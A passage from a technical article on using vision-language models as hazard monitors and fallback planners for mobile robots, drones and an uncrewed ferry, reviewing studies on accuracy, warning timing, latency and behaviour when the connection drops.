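| HuRoN | 16,862 | contact, or a person closer than 0.6 m | a person 0.6 to 1.2 m away, or an active proximity sensor |
| TIAGo | 9,249 | an obstacle ahead closer than 0.35 m | an obstacle ahead 0.35 to 0.8 m away |
| CrowdBot | 8,801 | a person or obstacle closer than 0.5 m | a person or obstacle 0.5 to 1.2 m away |

All other images count as safe. That makes about 72 percent of the images safe, 24 percent potentially unsafe and 4 percent unsafe.

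The three models were Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision. Anyone can download them, and at 7 to 8 billion parameters they are small by current standards. All three received the same prompt, which told them to act as a safety monitor and defined the levels. In a safe state, the robot does not need to slow down, stop or avoid anything. A potentially unsafe state may soon become unsafe if the robot keeps moving. An unsafe state means contact, extreme closeness or a collision that the robot can no longer avoid. The prompt omitted the distances in the table because they would have revealed the labeling rule.

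Each model received a sequence of consecutive images ending with the current one. The sequence length ranged from 2 to 32 images in steps of two. The images came either alone or with readings from odometry, which tracks the robot's own motion, and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. Three models, two kinds of input and 16 sequence lengths make 96 configurations.

### Accuracy, confidence and history length

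Qwen had the highest accuracy, between 71.7 and 73.4 percent with images alone. A program that always answered "safe" would score 71.6 percent, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Macro-F1 is more informative because it gives the three levels equal weight and penalizes both misses and false alarms. Qwen's best Macro-F1 was 45 percent, compared with 28 percent for that program.

Given 32 images and no other data, Qwen recognized 92 percent of the safe images, 31 percent of the potentially unsafe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Adding odometry and LiDAR raised its recognition of potentially unsafe images to 50 percent, but the overall differences between the two kinds of input were mostly too small to be statistically reliable for Qwen. None of the 96 configurations recognized more than 1.06 percent of the unsafe images, or about 15 out of 1,419.

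Part of this failure may come from the labels. HuRoN counts a person 0.55 meters away as "unsafe", but a model that doesn't know the threshold could reasonably call that "potentially unsafe". Farooq and colleagues also suspect that images from the moment of contact are often blurred or blocked. But the LiDAR data included the distance to obstacles, and a rule comparing it with 0.35 meters would have reproduced the "unsafe" labels for the TIAGo almost by definition.

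The study therefore tests VLMs on a task that a laser scanner already does well, not on the hazards that led engineers to consider VLMs. An article in The Robot Report describes a delivery-robot operator that uses a large VLM in the cloud to warn of crime scenes, emergency areas and wet cement that looks like ordinary sidewalk. A distance label would mark wet cement as safe.

A trigger can also take the model's confidence into account, for example by slowing the robot when the monitor is unsure. This works only if the model is more confident when it is right. Qwen's confidence correlated positively with correctness in every configuration, though the correlation was modest, between 0.29 and 0.35 with images alone. InternVL's correlation with images alone was negative wherever the study could calculate it, falling as low as −0.52, so a trigger that relied only on its confident answers would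 have favored its mistakes. Farooq and colleagues also ranked the models by calibration, which measures whether answers given with, say, 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Qwen ranked first overall and InternVL last.

A single image can't show whether a person is approaching or walking away, but adding more images didn't always improve accuracy. When odometry and LiDAR were available, Qwen's accuracy rose from 69 percent with 2 images to 73 percent with 32. With images alone, InternVL's accuracy fell from 66 percent with 2 images to 49 percent with 18. Longer histories also need more memory, and 32 images was the most that all the models could handle on the study's computers.

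### How to score a warning

For the timing test, Farooq and colleagues treated the answer "potentially unsafe" as a warning and compared its time with the start of the unsafe event. The robot needs some of the lead time to react and brake:

$$T_{\text{lead}} = t_{\text{unsafe}} - t_{\text{warning}}, \qquad T_{\text{required}} = T_{\text{reaction}} + \frac{v}{a} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

Here $v$ is the robot's speed and $a$ its braking deceleration, so $v/a$ is the time it takes to stop. Each event then has one of four outcomes:

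- The warning is actionable if the lead time is at least $T_{\text{required}}$ but exceeds it by no more than an allowed interval, which the study varied from 1 to 5 seconds.
- It is too early if the lead time is longer than that.
- It is too late if it comes before the event but leaves less than $T_{\text{required}}$.
- The event is missed if no warning comes before it starts.

Suppose a robot drives at 1 meter per second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared, so it needs 1 second to stop. With half a second each for reaction and margin, $T_{\text{required}}$ is 2 seconds. If the allowed interval is 3 seconds, a warning is actionable when it comes between 5 and 2 seconds before the event. These numbers are illustrative because the article does not give the reaction time, deceleration or margin that Farooq and colleagues assumed. The formula has no separate term for the time the model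 takes to answer.

The recordings contained 86 unsafe events. Farooq and colleagues scored 24 configurations that had done well in the history comparison, 17 with InternVL and 7 with Qwen. The table shows the results for five of them at the most lenient interval, 5 seconds.

| Configuration | Actionable | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
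| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 images with odometry and LiDAR | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images with odometry and LiDAR | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen, 32 images with odometry and LiDAR | 14 | 42 | 10 | 20 |

InternVL with two images gave actionable warnings for the largest share of events, but that share was only 22 percent, and it was 10 percent with an allowed interval of 1 second. Most warnings came too early. Slowing down ten seconds early does little harm, but a robot that stops that early may block a corridor for no visible reason. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) scores timing differently. In its video test, the model has to identify the last moment at which an intervention could have prevented an injury.

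InternVL anticipated 84 unsafe events with six images, but without a false alarm rate, this count is weak evidence that the model can predict unsafe events. The analysis starts from the unsafe events, so it leaves out warnings that were not followed by one. A model that answered "potentially unsafe" for every image would anticipate every event.

### Why the best classifier was not the best early warner

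Qwen with 32 images and sensor data was 73 percent accurate but missed 20 events, while InternVL with six images was only 54 percent accurate but missed two. The more accurate model missed more events partly because most of the images are safe. A model that often answers "safe" gains accuracy, but it is also more likely to give no warning before an event.

HuRoN's labels describe the robot's present distance from a person, whereas a warning is about the future. A robot driving at 1 meter per second toward a person who stands still crosses the whole "potentially unsafe" range, from 1.2 to 0.6 meters, in 0.6 seconds. A perfect classifier would therefore warn 0.6 seconds before the distance falls to 0.6 meters, which is too late for a robot that needs 2 seconds. A model that warned 3 seconds ahead would leave enough time, but the image would still be labeled "safe", so the classification score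 would count the warning as an error.

Newer and larger models show a similar split. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, on short simulated indoor clips. In one task, the models had to identify whether the robot was touching a person, touching furniture or a wall, or touching nothing. In the other, they had to predict whether such a collision would happen within about a second.

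GPT-5.5 with four camera views had the best Macro-F1 for recognizing present contact, at 56 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Macro-F1 for warning, at 51 percent, using color-coded depth images from a camera on the robot's arm and another on the person's head. A human expert with four views scored 74 percent for present contact and 75 percent for warning.

Wang and colleagues also included near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 meters of a person without colliding. GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm on 77 percent of them when given ordinary images from the arm and head cameras. When an overhead map of the robot's and the person's paths replaced the images, false alarms fell to 34 percent, but the score for present contact dropped from 51 to 37 percent. The map showed where the robot and the person were heading but did not reliably show whether they touched.

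To test whether simulation was to blame, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 clips of a real robot among people. It raised an alarm on 10 of 12 near misses. Its verdicts almost always agreed with its own estimates of distance and movement, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the distances measured by motion capture. This is a good reason to measure distance with a sensor and use the VLM to interpret what the objects mean.

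### From a yes/no question to structured steps

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, studied the form of the question on photographs of real roads. Their simplest prompt asked whether the traffic scene was anomalous, yes or no. Their structured method, SAVANT, uses five queries instead:

1. Four queries ask the model to describe the street, the infrastructure such as signs and signals, the movable objects, and the environment, which includes weather and light.
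2. A fifth query supplies the image again with all four descriptions. It asks the model to check each layer, then how the layers fit together, and then to give a verdict with reasons.

The comparison between layers matters for cases like the truck carrying traffic lights, which combines ordinary infrastructure with an ordinary vehicle.

The table gives the results for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The test set had equal numbers of anomalous and normal scenes, so the false alarm rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

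| What the model received | Form of the question | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| image | yes or no | 62% | 16% |
| free description | yes or no | 40% | 10% |
| image and free description | yes or no | 66% | 12% |
| image | by layer | 94% | 38% |
| descriptions of the four layers | by layer | 92% | 38% |
| image and descriptions of the four layers | by layer | 90% | 20% |
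| the same, with automatically tuned prompts | by layer | 90% | 13% |

Asking about each layer made the model detect far more anomalies, but it also more than doubled false alarms. Only the combination of image and layered descriptions kept most of the gain while avoiding most of the extra false alarms. Part of what looks like better reasoning in the fourth row is a lower threshold for raising an alarm.

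The rows without an image help compare text with images as input. AESOP's text detector handled new routes better than its image detector did. In the SAVANT tests, a free description lost many of the anomalies, but a description that covered each layer recovered them. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* reports that models generally scored lower on images and video than on text in its danger tests. This result does not justify converting images to text, because the conversion may drop the detail that matters.

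Structured questioning did not reliably help small models. With the image alone, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fell from 55 to 45 percent accuracy when the question went layer by layer, on a test where guessing would give 50. The full method brought it to 59 percent. Farooq and colleagues used a model of this size, which might be small enough to run on a robot. The five queries took about 18 seconds in total with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models need the structure less. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85 percent accuracy with the plain yes/no question, the same as the older model with the untuned five-query method, but it took 25 seconds per answer.

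Brusnicki and colleagues then trained the small Qwen model on about 4,000 labeled road images. It then needed only one query and 0.08 seconds, and its accuracy rose to 94 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the initial labels, which two people reviewed and corrected. The training and test images came from the same collection and went through the same process. The 94 percent may therefore partly measure how well the model learned patterns specific to that process, and roads unlike those in the collection would be a harder test.

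A model can also be asked for a graded answer instead of yes or no. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026) uses four levels, from minimum to high danger, for 1,243 images of people near a robot. An engineer can then assign a mild response to moderate danger and a stop to high danger. A model's probabilities for each answer can also serve as a score, with a threshold the engineer chooses. But such a score has to be checked against real outcomes before a trigger depends on it, as InternVL's confidence figures show.

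The prompt can also describe the task and the robot. The plain question about a "traffic scene" describes neither, so it is about what is unusual on roads in general. Farooq and colleagues based each level on whether the robot has to slow down or stop. Wang and colleagues included the robot's footprint (1.0 by 0.5 meters) and the position of its arm camera, because a gap beside a table may be wide enough for one robot but not another. Even with this information, the models correctly identified current contact with furniture or walls in only 21 percent of the clips.

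### Danger or mere oddity

Some prompts cover both dangerous and unusual things. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) prompts a model to list all "hazards and anomalies" on the road, then uses a language model to rank the results by danger. A robot that acts on such a list may stop for something unusual but not dangerous.

In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) had the model judge hazards and anomalies independently, so an image could be safe, anomalous, hazardous, or both anomalous and hazardous. Their prompt defines a hazard as something that would realistically cause immediate harm under normal interaction, and an anomaly as something that clearly violates expectations for the place. The test used 610 artificially generated images of places such as construction sites and disaster areas. The researchers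 labeled the images themselves and discarded those on which they could not agree.

Gemini 3 Flash gave the best combined result when the prompt included four worked examples, one for each class. It got 23 percent of the individual labels wrong. The published precision and recall imply that it found 88 percent of the hazards and called 19 percent of the harmless images hazardous. It did worse on anomalies, finding 79 percent of them and raising false alarms on 41 percent of the images without one. The human labelers also disagreed more about anomalies than about hazards, which suggests that the anomaly category is less clear.

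When the prompt had the same model answer the hazard question and the anomaly question in separate steps, the model found 96 percent of the hazards but called 36 percent of the harmless images hazardous. As with SAVANT, step-by-step questions produced more correct alarms and more false ones.

Indukuri and colleagues also replaced the images with detailed captions, expecting models to reason better from text, but most results became slightly worse. They suspect the captions, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote without being given the task, left out details that mattered for the decision.

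They conclude that VLMs often mistake unusual scenes for dangerous ones. One model classified a person with ketchup on them as in danger because it mistook the ketchup for blood. However, the published scores combine false alarms on strange but harmless images with those on ordinary images, so they do not show how often strangeness caused the error.

Another test used images from *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026), a study of how VLMs overreact to harmless scenes that resemble emergencies. Indukuri and colleagues ran their four-way prompt without examples, then counted "anomalous" as safe and "both" as dangerous. Across the models, their prompt was significantly more accurate than the original, which asked only whether the scene was safe or dangerous. The new prompt also contained definitions, so the extra category may not explain all of the improvement. With worked examples, the four-way prompt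 did poorly on these images, although examples had given the best results on the researchers' own set.

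## Slow models on moving robots: cached reasoning and aging verdicts

A robot that keeps moving while a model examines an image covers a distance that engineers can work out in advance. At speed $v$ and with braking deceleration $a$, the robot comes to rest at a distance $d$ from the place where its camera took the image:

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{capture}} + t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{inference}} + t_{\text{actuation}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

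The robot keeps moving while the camera captures and delivers the image, the image and the answer cross any network, the model produces the answer, and the motors start on the new command. At 2.5 meters per second, the robot travels 3.75 meters during a 1.5-second answer and about 47 meters during GPT-4's 18.9-second average from the AESOP tests. Braking at an illustrative 2.5 meters per second squared adds 1.25 meters in either case.

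The same formula gives a speed limit. If a model can recognize a hazard from 10 meters away and the robot has the same brakes, a total delay of 1.5 seconds limits the robot to 4.3 meters per second. A delay of 18.9 seconds lowers the limit to 0.5 meters per second, well below walking pace.

A hazard that appears just after the camera takes an image won't be captured until the next one. If the monitor starts a new query only when the last one has finished, this wait can almost double the delay. With the 1.5-second response time, the robot can then travel up to 7.5 meters before an answer that reflects the hazard arrives.

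*Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) reports the time from image capture to finished answer on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2024, ran both on a server near the robot and through a cloud service. The average was 1.60 seconds on the nearby server and 1.69 seconds through the cloud, a difference of only 5 percent. Generating the text took more than 85 percent of the time on the nearby server, so for a model like this, shortening the answer saves much more time than moving the server closer to the robot.

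### FORTRESS: most of the reasoning comes before the alarm

A robot can also do its slow reasoning while nothing is wrong. FORTRESS, a system Ganai and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025, is built on this idea. Unlike AESOP, it has no prepared landing sites, only short descriptions of good ones, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs".

During normal flight, the system uses large models for two jobs:

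1. A VLM called Molmo receives the camera image and a request to point to places that match the description. It returns pixel coordinates. The system converts them into positions in the world with the help of a depth camera and stores them as fallback goals.
2. A general-purpose model receives a description of the surroundings, and an image if it can process one, and lists what could go wrong there in a few words each. Typical entries are "Near Human", "High Temperature" and "Worker Injury". Ganai and colleagues call these failure modes.

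A smaller model then turns each failure mode $\phi$ into an embedding $e_\phi$. The system compares it with the embeddings of $N$ descriptions of scenes that the robot has handled safely. The comparison uses a function called "sim", which is 1 minus the cosine similarity in AESOP's fast detector. Despite its name, it is therefore a distance. Each failure mode gets its own threshold:

$$\Delta_\phi = \sup\left\{\, \delta : \left|\{\, e_s : \text{sim}(e_s, e_\phi) \ge \delta \,\}\right| \ge (1-\varepsilon)N \right\}$$

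Here $e_s$ stands for the embedding of a safe description, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of safe descriptions that may fall inside the threshold. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, at least 95 percent of the safe descriptions lie at distance $\Delta_\phi$ or farther from the failure mode. After an alarm, the system describes everything within a radius $l_\phi$ of a position $x$ and computes a cost:

$$\theta_\phi(x) = \Delta_\phi - \text{sim}\big(\text{Embed}(\text{nearby}(x, l_\phi)),\, e_\phi\big)$$

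A positive cost marks the position as unsafe. For example, if the threshold for "High Temperature" is 0.40 and the description of a burning roof lies at a distance of 0.31, the cost is 0.09 and the planner treats the roof as an obstacle.

The planner looks for a path $\tau$ that reaches a stored goal, stays there, and keeps the worst cost anywhere along the way as low as possible:

$$\Theta^* = \min_{\tau}\ \max_{h}\ \max_{x \in \tau}\ \theta_h(x)$$

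The hazards $h$ include every failure mode and ordinary collisions. If $\Theta^*$ is zero or less, the robot has a path that avoids all of them. Otherwise, the planner tries another goal. The planner approximates this search by growing a tree of random short movements and discarding those that enter an unsafe area.

AESOP's fast detector flags anything unfamiliar, whereas FORTRESS measures how close a scene is to a named danger. When Ganai and colleagues replaced the ten or so failure modes with the single word "Safe" and measured closeness to that, the three embedding models they report did little better than guessing. Naming specific dangers is therefore important, but each added failure mode adds another chance of a false alarm, and the detector may miss a danger unlike any on the list.

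### How accurate and how fast it was

Ganai and colleagues tested this classification on artificial descriptions for boats and road vehicles, and on recordings from an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. The hazards in the room included cables, caution tape and a person on a ladder. For comparison, they asked three language models directly whether each scene was safe. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes passed. Guessing would score 0.50.

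| Method | Boat | Road vehicle | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS has the best score in every column, but with a different embedding model each time. Qwen2 was the weakest of the three on the artificial descriptions and the strongest on the real robot. An engineer choosing from the artificial tests would have picked one of the other two, which missed 41 and 49 percent of the unsafe scenes in the construction room and scored below o3-mini and o4-mini there. So FORTRESS's accuracy advantage over prompted reasoning models depends on choosing the right embedding model beforehand,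 and the artificial data did not help with that choice. The prompted models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may perform differently against FORTRESS.

The advantage in speed is clearer. o3-mini took 3.23 seconds per answer and o4-mini 2.68, while GPT-4o, with a bare yes or no, took 0.49. The following times come from FORTRESS on a real drone:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
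| Molmo proposes landing points | before the alarm | 5.82 s |
| A large model lists failure modes | before the alarm | 3.68 to 15.65 s, depending on the model |
| Thresholds from the safe descriptions | before the alarm | 3.91 to 5.43 s |
| Safety check | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Path planning | after the alarm | 1.28 s |

The planner now causes most of the delay after an alarm. At 2.5 meters per second, the robot travels 3.2 meters in 1.28 seconds, not much less than it would during the 1.5-second answer in the opening example. The robot still needs a safe way to move during that time, and AESOP's shared path segment could provide one.

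The times in this table also exclude the camera and the monitor, because Ganai and colleagues assume that a separate monitor raises the alarm before FORTRESS finds a safer way out. For the same reason, the accuracy figures don't cover cases where the monitor fails to raise an alarm.

In the CARLA simulator, a drone had to land on a roof in a city where people, fire trucks and traffic cones occupied some of the roofs. FORTRESS produced safe plans in more than 90 percent of cases. A planner adapted from AESOP received the same goals but avoided only collisions, and it routed the drone close to a fire truck and a rooftop party. Another planner kept the drone 4 meters away from every detected object and often found no path at all. In a laboratory demonstration, for which no success rate was given, a real drone landed on a garden roof and avoided roofs that were on fire, had construction work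 or were used for parking.

### When the stored goals go out of date

A roof that was empty when Molmo pointed to it may have people on it by the time of the alarm. Molmo's answer is already almost six seconds old when it arrives. The drone's movement in that time does no harm, because the system stores positions in world coordinates rather than image coordinates.

FORTRESS has a partial defense, because it computes the costs from what the object detectors find after the alarm. If they detect people on the stored roof, the cost there rises and the planner rejects that roof. In the simulation, detection was unreliable from far away, so the drone followed its path for at most 15 short steps before looking and planning again. In another example from Ganai and colleagues, the robot first planned to land on the ground, then switched to a building when a falling box and a skydiver descended into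 its way.

This defense works only if the detectors can see the change, the change resembles a failure mode on the list, and another goal is still close enough. A drone that discovers the party only when it is just above the roof may have passed the alternatives. The list of failure modes also goes out of date, for example when a delivery robot leaves a shopping street and enters a building site. Ganai and colleagues suggest a new query when the robot enters a new area, but they did not measure how performance falls as the stored goals get older. They leave moving goals, such as a gap in a lane of traffic, to future work.

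### Verdicts with an expiry time

Some robots use a VLM's judgment continuously, to decide how much room to give the thing ahead. Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, built such a system, called AlphaAdj. It rests on a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive while the robot is clear of an obstacle and zero at the limit of the permitted distance. A filter adjusts the robot's commands so that

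$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The closer the robot gets, the more slowly it may approach. A small $\alpha$ makes it turn or slow down early, and a large one lets it come closer first. Distance and speed determine the highest $\alpha$ allowed, and the VLM can only lower it.

AlphaAdj sends a camera image to the VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, and asks how strongly the robot should yield to what it sees, on a scale from 0 to 1. It makes one pass through the model and averages the possible next digits, weighted by their probability, instead of waiting for a written answer. If the model puts equal weight on 4 and 6, the caution score is 0.5. The round trip took 0.158 seconds on average over 280 calls to a locally hosted model. Meanwhile, the controller runs 60 times per second with the latest score.

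In simulation, the robot passed a person at 1.55 meters and a harmless object in the same position at 1.14 meters. When it used only distance and speed, it passed both at 0.96 meters. The extra room helped in a cluttered warehouse where a standing person suddenly started walking. AlphaAdj avoided contact in every trial, while three controllers without a VLM hit the person every time. These trials repeated one scripted movement, so they don't measure how often the method would help in general. A real wheeled robot also steered around a person, again as a demonstration.

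AlphaAdj discards a score after 1.8 seconds and then relies on distance and speed alone. In that time, the robot covers at most 0.9 meters at its top speed of 0.5 meters per second, but a person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 2.5 meters. AlphaAdj also counts a score's age from when the score arrives. This hardly matters with a delay of 0.158 seconds, but over a bad connection the controller would treat a score for a five-second-old image as new.

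The expiry rule also makes the robot less cautious when the VLM stops responding, because the VLM can only add caution and that caution ends when its last verdict expires. A robot that loses its VLM next to a person goes back to treating the person as it would a box.

### A margin that widens as the verdict ages

Designers can reverse this, so that old information makes the robot more careful. Let $p$ be the robot's degree of belief that the thing ahead is a person. A new verdict sets it to $p_0$. As the verdict's age $\tau$ grows, the belief drifts toward a cautious default $\bar p$, and the robot's distance $m$ follows it:

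$$p(\tau) = \bar p + (p_0 - \bar p)\,e^{-\tau/T}, \qquad m(\tau) = m_{\text{object}} + p(\tau)\,(m_{\text{person}} - m_{\text{object}})$$

The constant $T$ sets how quickly a verdict loses its influence. Suppose the robot keeps 0.3 meters from objects and 1.5 meters from people, its default belief that an obstacle is a person is 0.8, and $T$ is one second. A VLM verdict of "object" lowers the belief to 0.1. The margin is then 0.42 meters at first, 0.95 meters after one second and 1.22 meters after three, unless a new verdict arrives.

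With the aging margin, the robot can pass a box in a narrow corridor as long as fresh verdicts keep coming, and it backs off when they stop. If it always kept 1.5 meters away, it could never pass. If it trusted the latest verdict regardless of age, it would stay at 0.42 meters even when someone had stepped in front of the box since the last image.

A verdict's age must be counted from when the image was taken, so if the model needs half a second to answer, the margin in the example should already be 0.75 meters when the answer arrives. The robot's tracking software must notice when a person has replaced the box and reset the belief to the default, or the robot will apply the box's verdict to the person. The robot also needs extra room for the distance that it and the person can close while it reacts.

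Aging a verdict doesn't correct it if it was wrong. When the VLM has just mistaken a person for an object, the margin is at its smallest. A system that relies on this rule for safety needs a lower limit on its belief that a person is there whenever one is, and a VLM's test accuracy on a few images can't establish that limit. A fixed minimum distance that no verdict can reduce is a simpler protection.

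A learned controller can also receive the age of the VLM's reasoning as an input. In *TIC-VLA* (2026), a VLM reasons in the background while a navigation policy acts on current images. The policy also receives the time since the reasoning began and how far the robot has moved and turned since then. It can use these to account for the robot's own motion, but it must rely on the new images for what people nearby have done in the meantime.

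### What a robot's own computer can run in 2026

The most useful recent timings come from control policies and a text-only planner rather than monitors, but the computation is similar. The length of the answer affects response time most. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a text model with 4 billion parameters took an average of 12.4 seconds to write about 335 tokens, or word fragments, on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots. At 27 tokens per second, writing accounts for practically all of that time. The same model took 4.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

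*LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) reports that a small policy that takes in images and produces at most 12 tokens runs in 0.15 seconds on a Jetson AGX Orin. The policy is quantized, meaning its weights are stored with fewer bits. The paper measures only timing and leaves tests of the robot's task performance for later.

Quantization helps because the computer must read all the model's weights from memory for every token the model generates. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 at 4 bits. According to *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), the Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's newer robot computer, can read 273 gigabytes per second. A 50-token answer therefore takes at least 2.6 seconds at 16 bits and 0.64 seconds at 4 bits. The Thor does arithmetic about six times as fast as the Orin but reads memory only a third faster, so upgrading speeds up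 long answers only a little.

For a single decision without written text, the published figures on the Thor are much lower:

- *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts one decision of the policy π0 at 0.053 seconds, with memory as the limit at every stage.
- *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* reports about five decisions per second, or 0.2 seconds each.
- *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates a minimum of 0.34 seconds for its own policy. On a desktop graphics card, the measured time was about twice the calculated minimum, so the real figure on the Thor is probably higher.

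These times may also be incomplete. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) times 18 policies on two robot computers and includes image preparation on the CPU, which none of the earlier studies in its comparison had timed.

A monitor that reads a score from one pass, as AlphaAdj does, should fall in roughly the same range. If the pass takes 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at 2.5 meters per second would travel half a meter before the score is ready, compared with 6.5 meters for the 50-token answer at 16 bits. An engineer can therefore compute the score continuously on board and save written explanations for when the robot can wait.

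Models that fit on a robot are weaker, though. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter model answered in less than half the cloud model's time, but accuracy on questions about robot scenes fell from 41 to 28 percent. Chen and Chandra gave their own small VLM and GPT-5.6 five matched pairs of images, with a person in one image of each pair and an object in the other. The caution scores for person and object differed by 0.14 with the small model and by 0.80 with GPT-5.6, which was too slow to use while driving. Training on the specific task can close part of this gap, as Brusnicki and colleagues found with road images.

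### When the connection drops

A robot that sends its images to a cloud model can't immediately tell a slow answer from a lost connection, so it needs a deadline. The average response time is a poor guide for setting one. In *DynaHMRC*, GPT-4o took 6.1 seconds on average over the network, but the slowest answer took 14.1 seconds.

At the deadline, the robot can continue with its distance sensors, as AlphaAdj does, if its present speed would be safe enough without a VLM. If engineers let it drive faster because a cloud model was checking for hazards, it has to slow down. In the opening example, the robot could drive at 4.3 meters per second with a cloud model that answered in 1.5 seconds and a recognition distance of 10 meters. With an onboard model that takes 12.4 seconds, the limit drops to 0.8 meters per second. A one-pass onboard score would be quick enough for the original speed, but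 a weaker model may recognize the hazard only from closer up, which would also lower the limit.

An aircraft can't solve this problem by slowing down, so it should choose a landing site before it loses its connection. FORTRESS helps by storing goals and failure modes on board, but its safety check may not work offline. The drone used OpenAI's embedding model, which runs only as an online service, so without a connection it could check only descriptions whose embeddings it had already stored. Qwen2 can run locally, but it has 7 billion parameters, as many as the Mistral model in the AESOP tests, and is probably about as slow.

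Short interruptions are common on mobile networks, and a robot that treats each one as an emergency would abandon many trips unnecessarily. It can instead slow down a little after the first missing answer, slow further after each additional one, and start the fallback while it can still reach a safe place. When the connection returns, it should send its newest image first, because answers about queued images would describe places it has already left.

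## Semantic Lookout: a vessel that chooses one cautious maneuver until a human takes over

A robot can call a person for help after an alarm, but the person needs time to understand the scene before taking control. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes Semantic Lookout, which steers a small uncrewed vessel during that time. A VLM chooses one short maneuver, and the vessel carries it out slowly until an operator on shore takes the joystick.

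AESOP's drone completes its fallback by landing, without human help. Christensen and colleagues wanted a human to take over from their vessel's fallback, because they designed the system around a draft safety code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The draft required a ship in trouble to enter a prepared fallback state and notify its operator, who had to be able to override it at any time. The navigation system could not change the voyage plan without approval. Stopping to wait for the operator would not always be safe, since a stopped vessel can be in more danger than a moving one.

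### From the alert to the joystick

The test vessel, milliAmpère, is a 5-meter ferry prototype. AESOP's fast detector, adapted to one-sentence descriptions of harbor images, raises the alert.

1. A neural network called eWaSR labels each pixel of one forward camera image as water or not water.
2. The system generates short, straight paths from the bow and projects them onto the image. It keeps a path only if every visible point lies on water and at least 40 pixels from anything else.
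3. It selects up to 15 of these paths, spread widely across the view, and draws them on the image with numbers. Number 0 means holding station, in which the thrusters keep the vessel where it is.
4. The VLM receives the numbered image and a prompt that tells it to prefer 0 when uncertain. It returns one number, with short notes on what it sees, why it matters and what to do.
5. A waypoint follower steers the vessel along the chosen path at 1 knot, half its normal speed. The system fixes the paths' positions in the world at the moment of the alert, so they stay in place while the model answers.
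6. The operator can take over with the joystick at any time.

The joystick and the autopilot share control for a short transition:

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

Here $\tau_m$ is the autopilot's command, $\tau_h$ the joystick's, and $\tau_d$ the command sent to the thrusters. When the operator moves the joystick, $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. The joystick takes effect immediately, but its command starts at half weight while the autopilot's starts at full weight. If the two commands are equal and opposite, the net thrust is in the autopilot's direction until a third of the transition has passed.

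### What the numbered options prevent

In Semantic Lookout, the worst the VLM can do is choose a slow, straight path across what eWaSR classified as open water, whereas a VLM that wrote its own steering commands could send the vessel into a quay. If no path passes the filter, or if the VLM doesn't answer in time or returns something unreadable, the vessel holds station and the system notifies the operator. Engineers can test the filter and the waypoint follower without predicting what the VLM will answer.

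The filter checks only for water, though, and water with a diver below it looks like any other water. If the VLM overlooks the diver's flag, no other step keeps the vessel away. The filter's 40-pixel margin also covers much less real distance near the bow than it does far away, and the system treats a thin strip at the bottom of the image as water regardless of what is there.

Sometimes the list has no good option, because all the paths lead forward and the VLM can't choose to back away. The single forward camera doesn't show a boat approaching from behind or a swimmer hidden by a moored vessel. The VLM also chooses only once, so the vessel won't change its path for a boat that crosses it later. The vessel holds station by default after every failure, but this doesn't help if a burning boat is drifting toward it.

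### Scene understanding and speed

Christensen and colleagues tested 21 model configurations on 40 harbor scenes, ten each with diver flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs. The diver flags and people overboard were real, but an image generator added the fires and warning signs to real photographs. GPT-5 graded each written answer against a short human-written description, giving up to 0.5 points for naming the hazard and up to 0.25 each for explaining the danger and suggesting a sensible action, for a maximum score of 1.

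| Model and reasoning effort | Average time | All scenes | Fire | Sign | Person overboard | Diver flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
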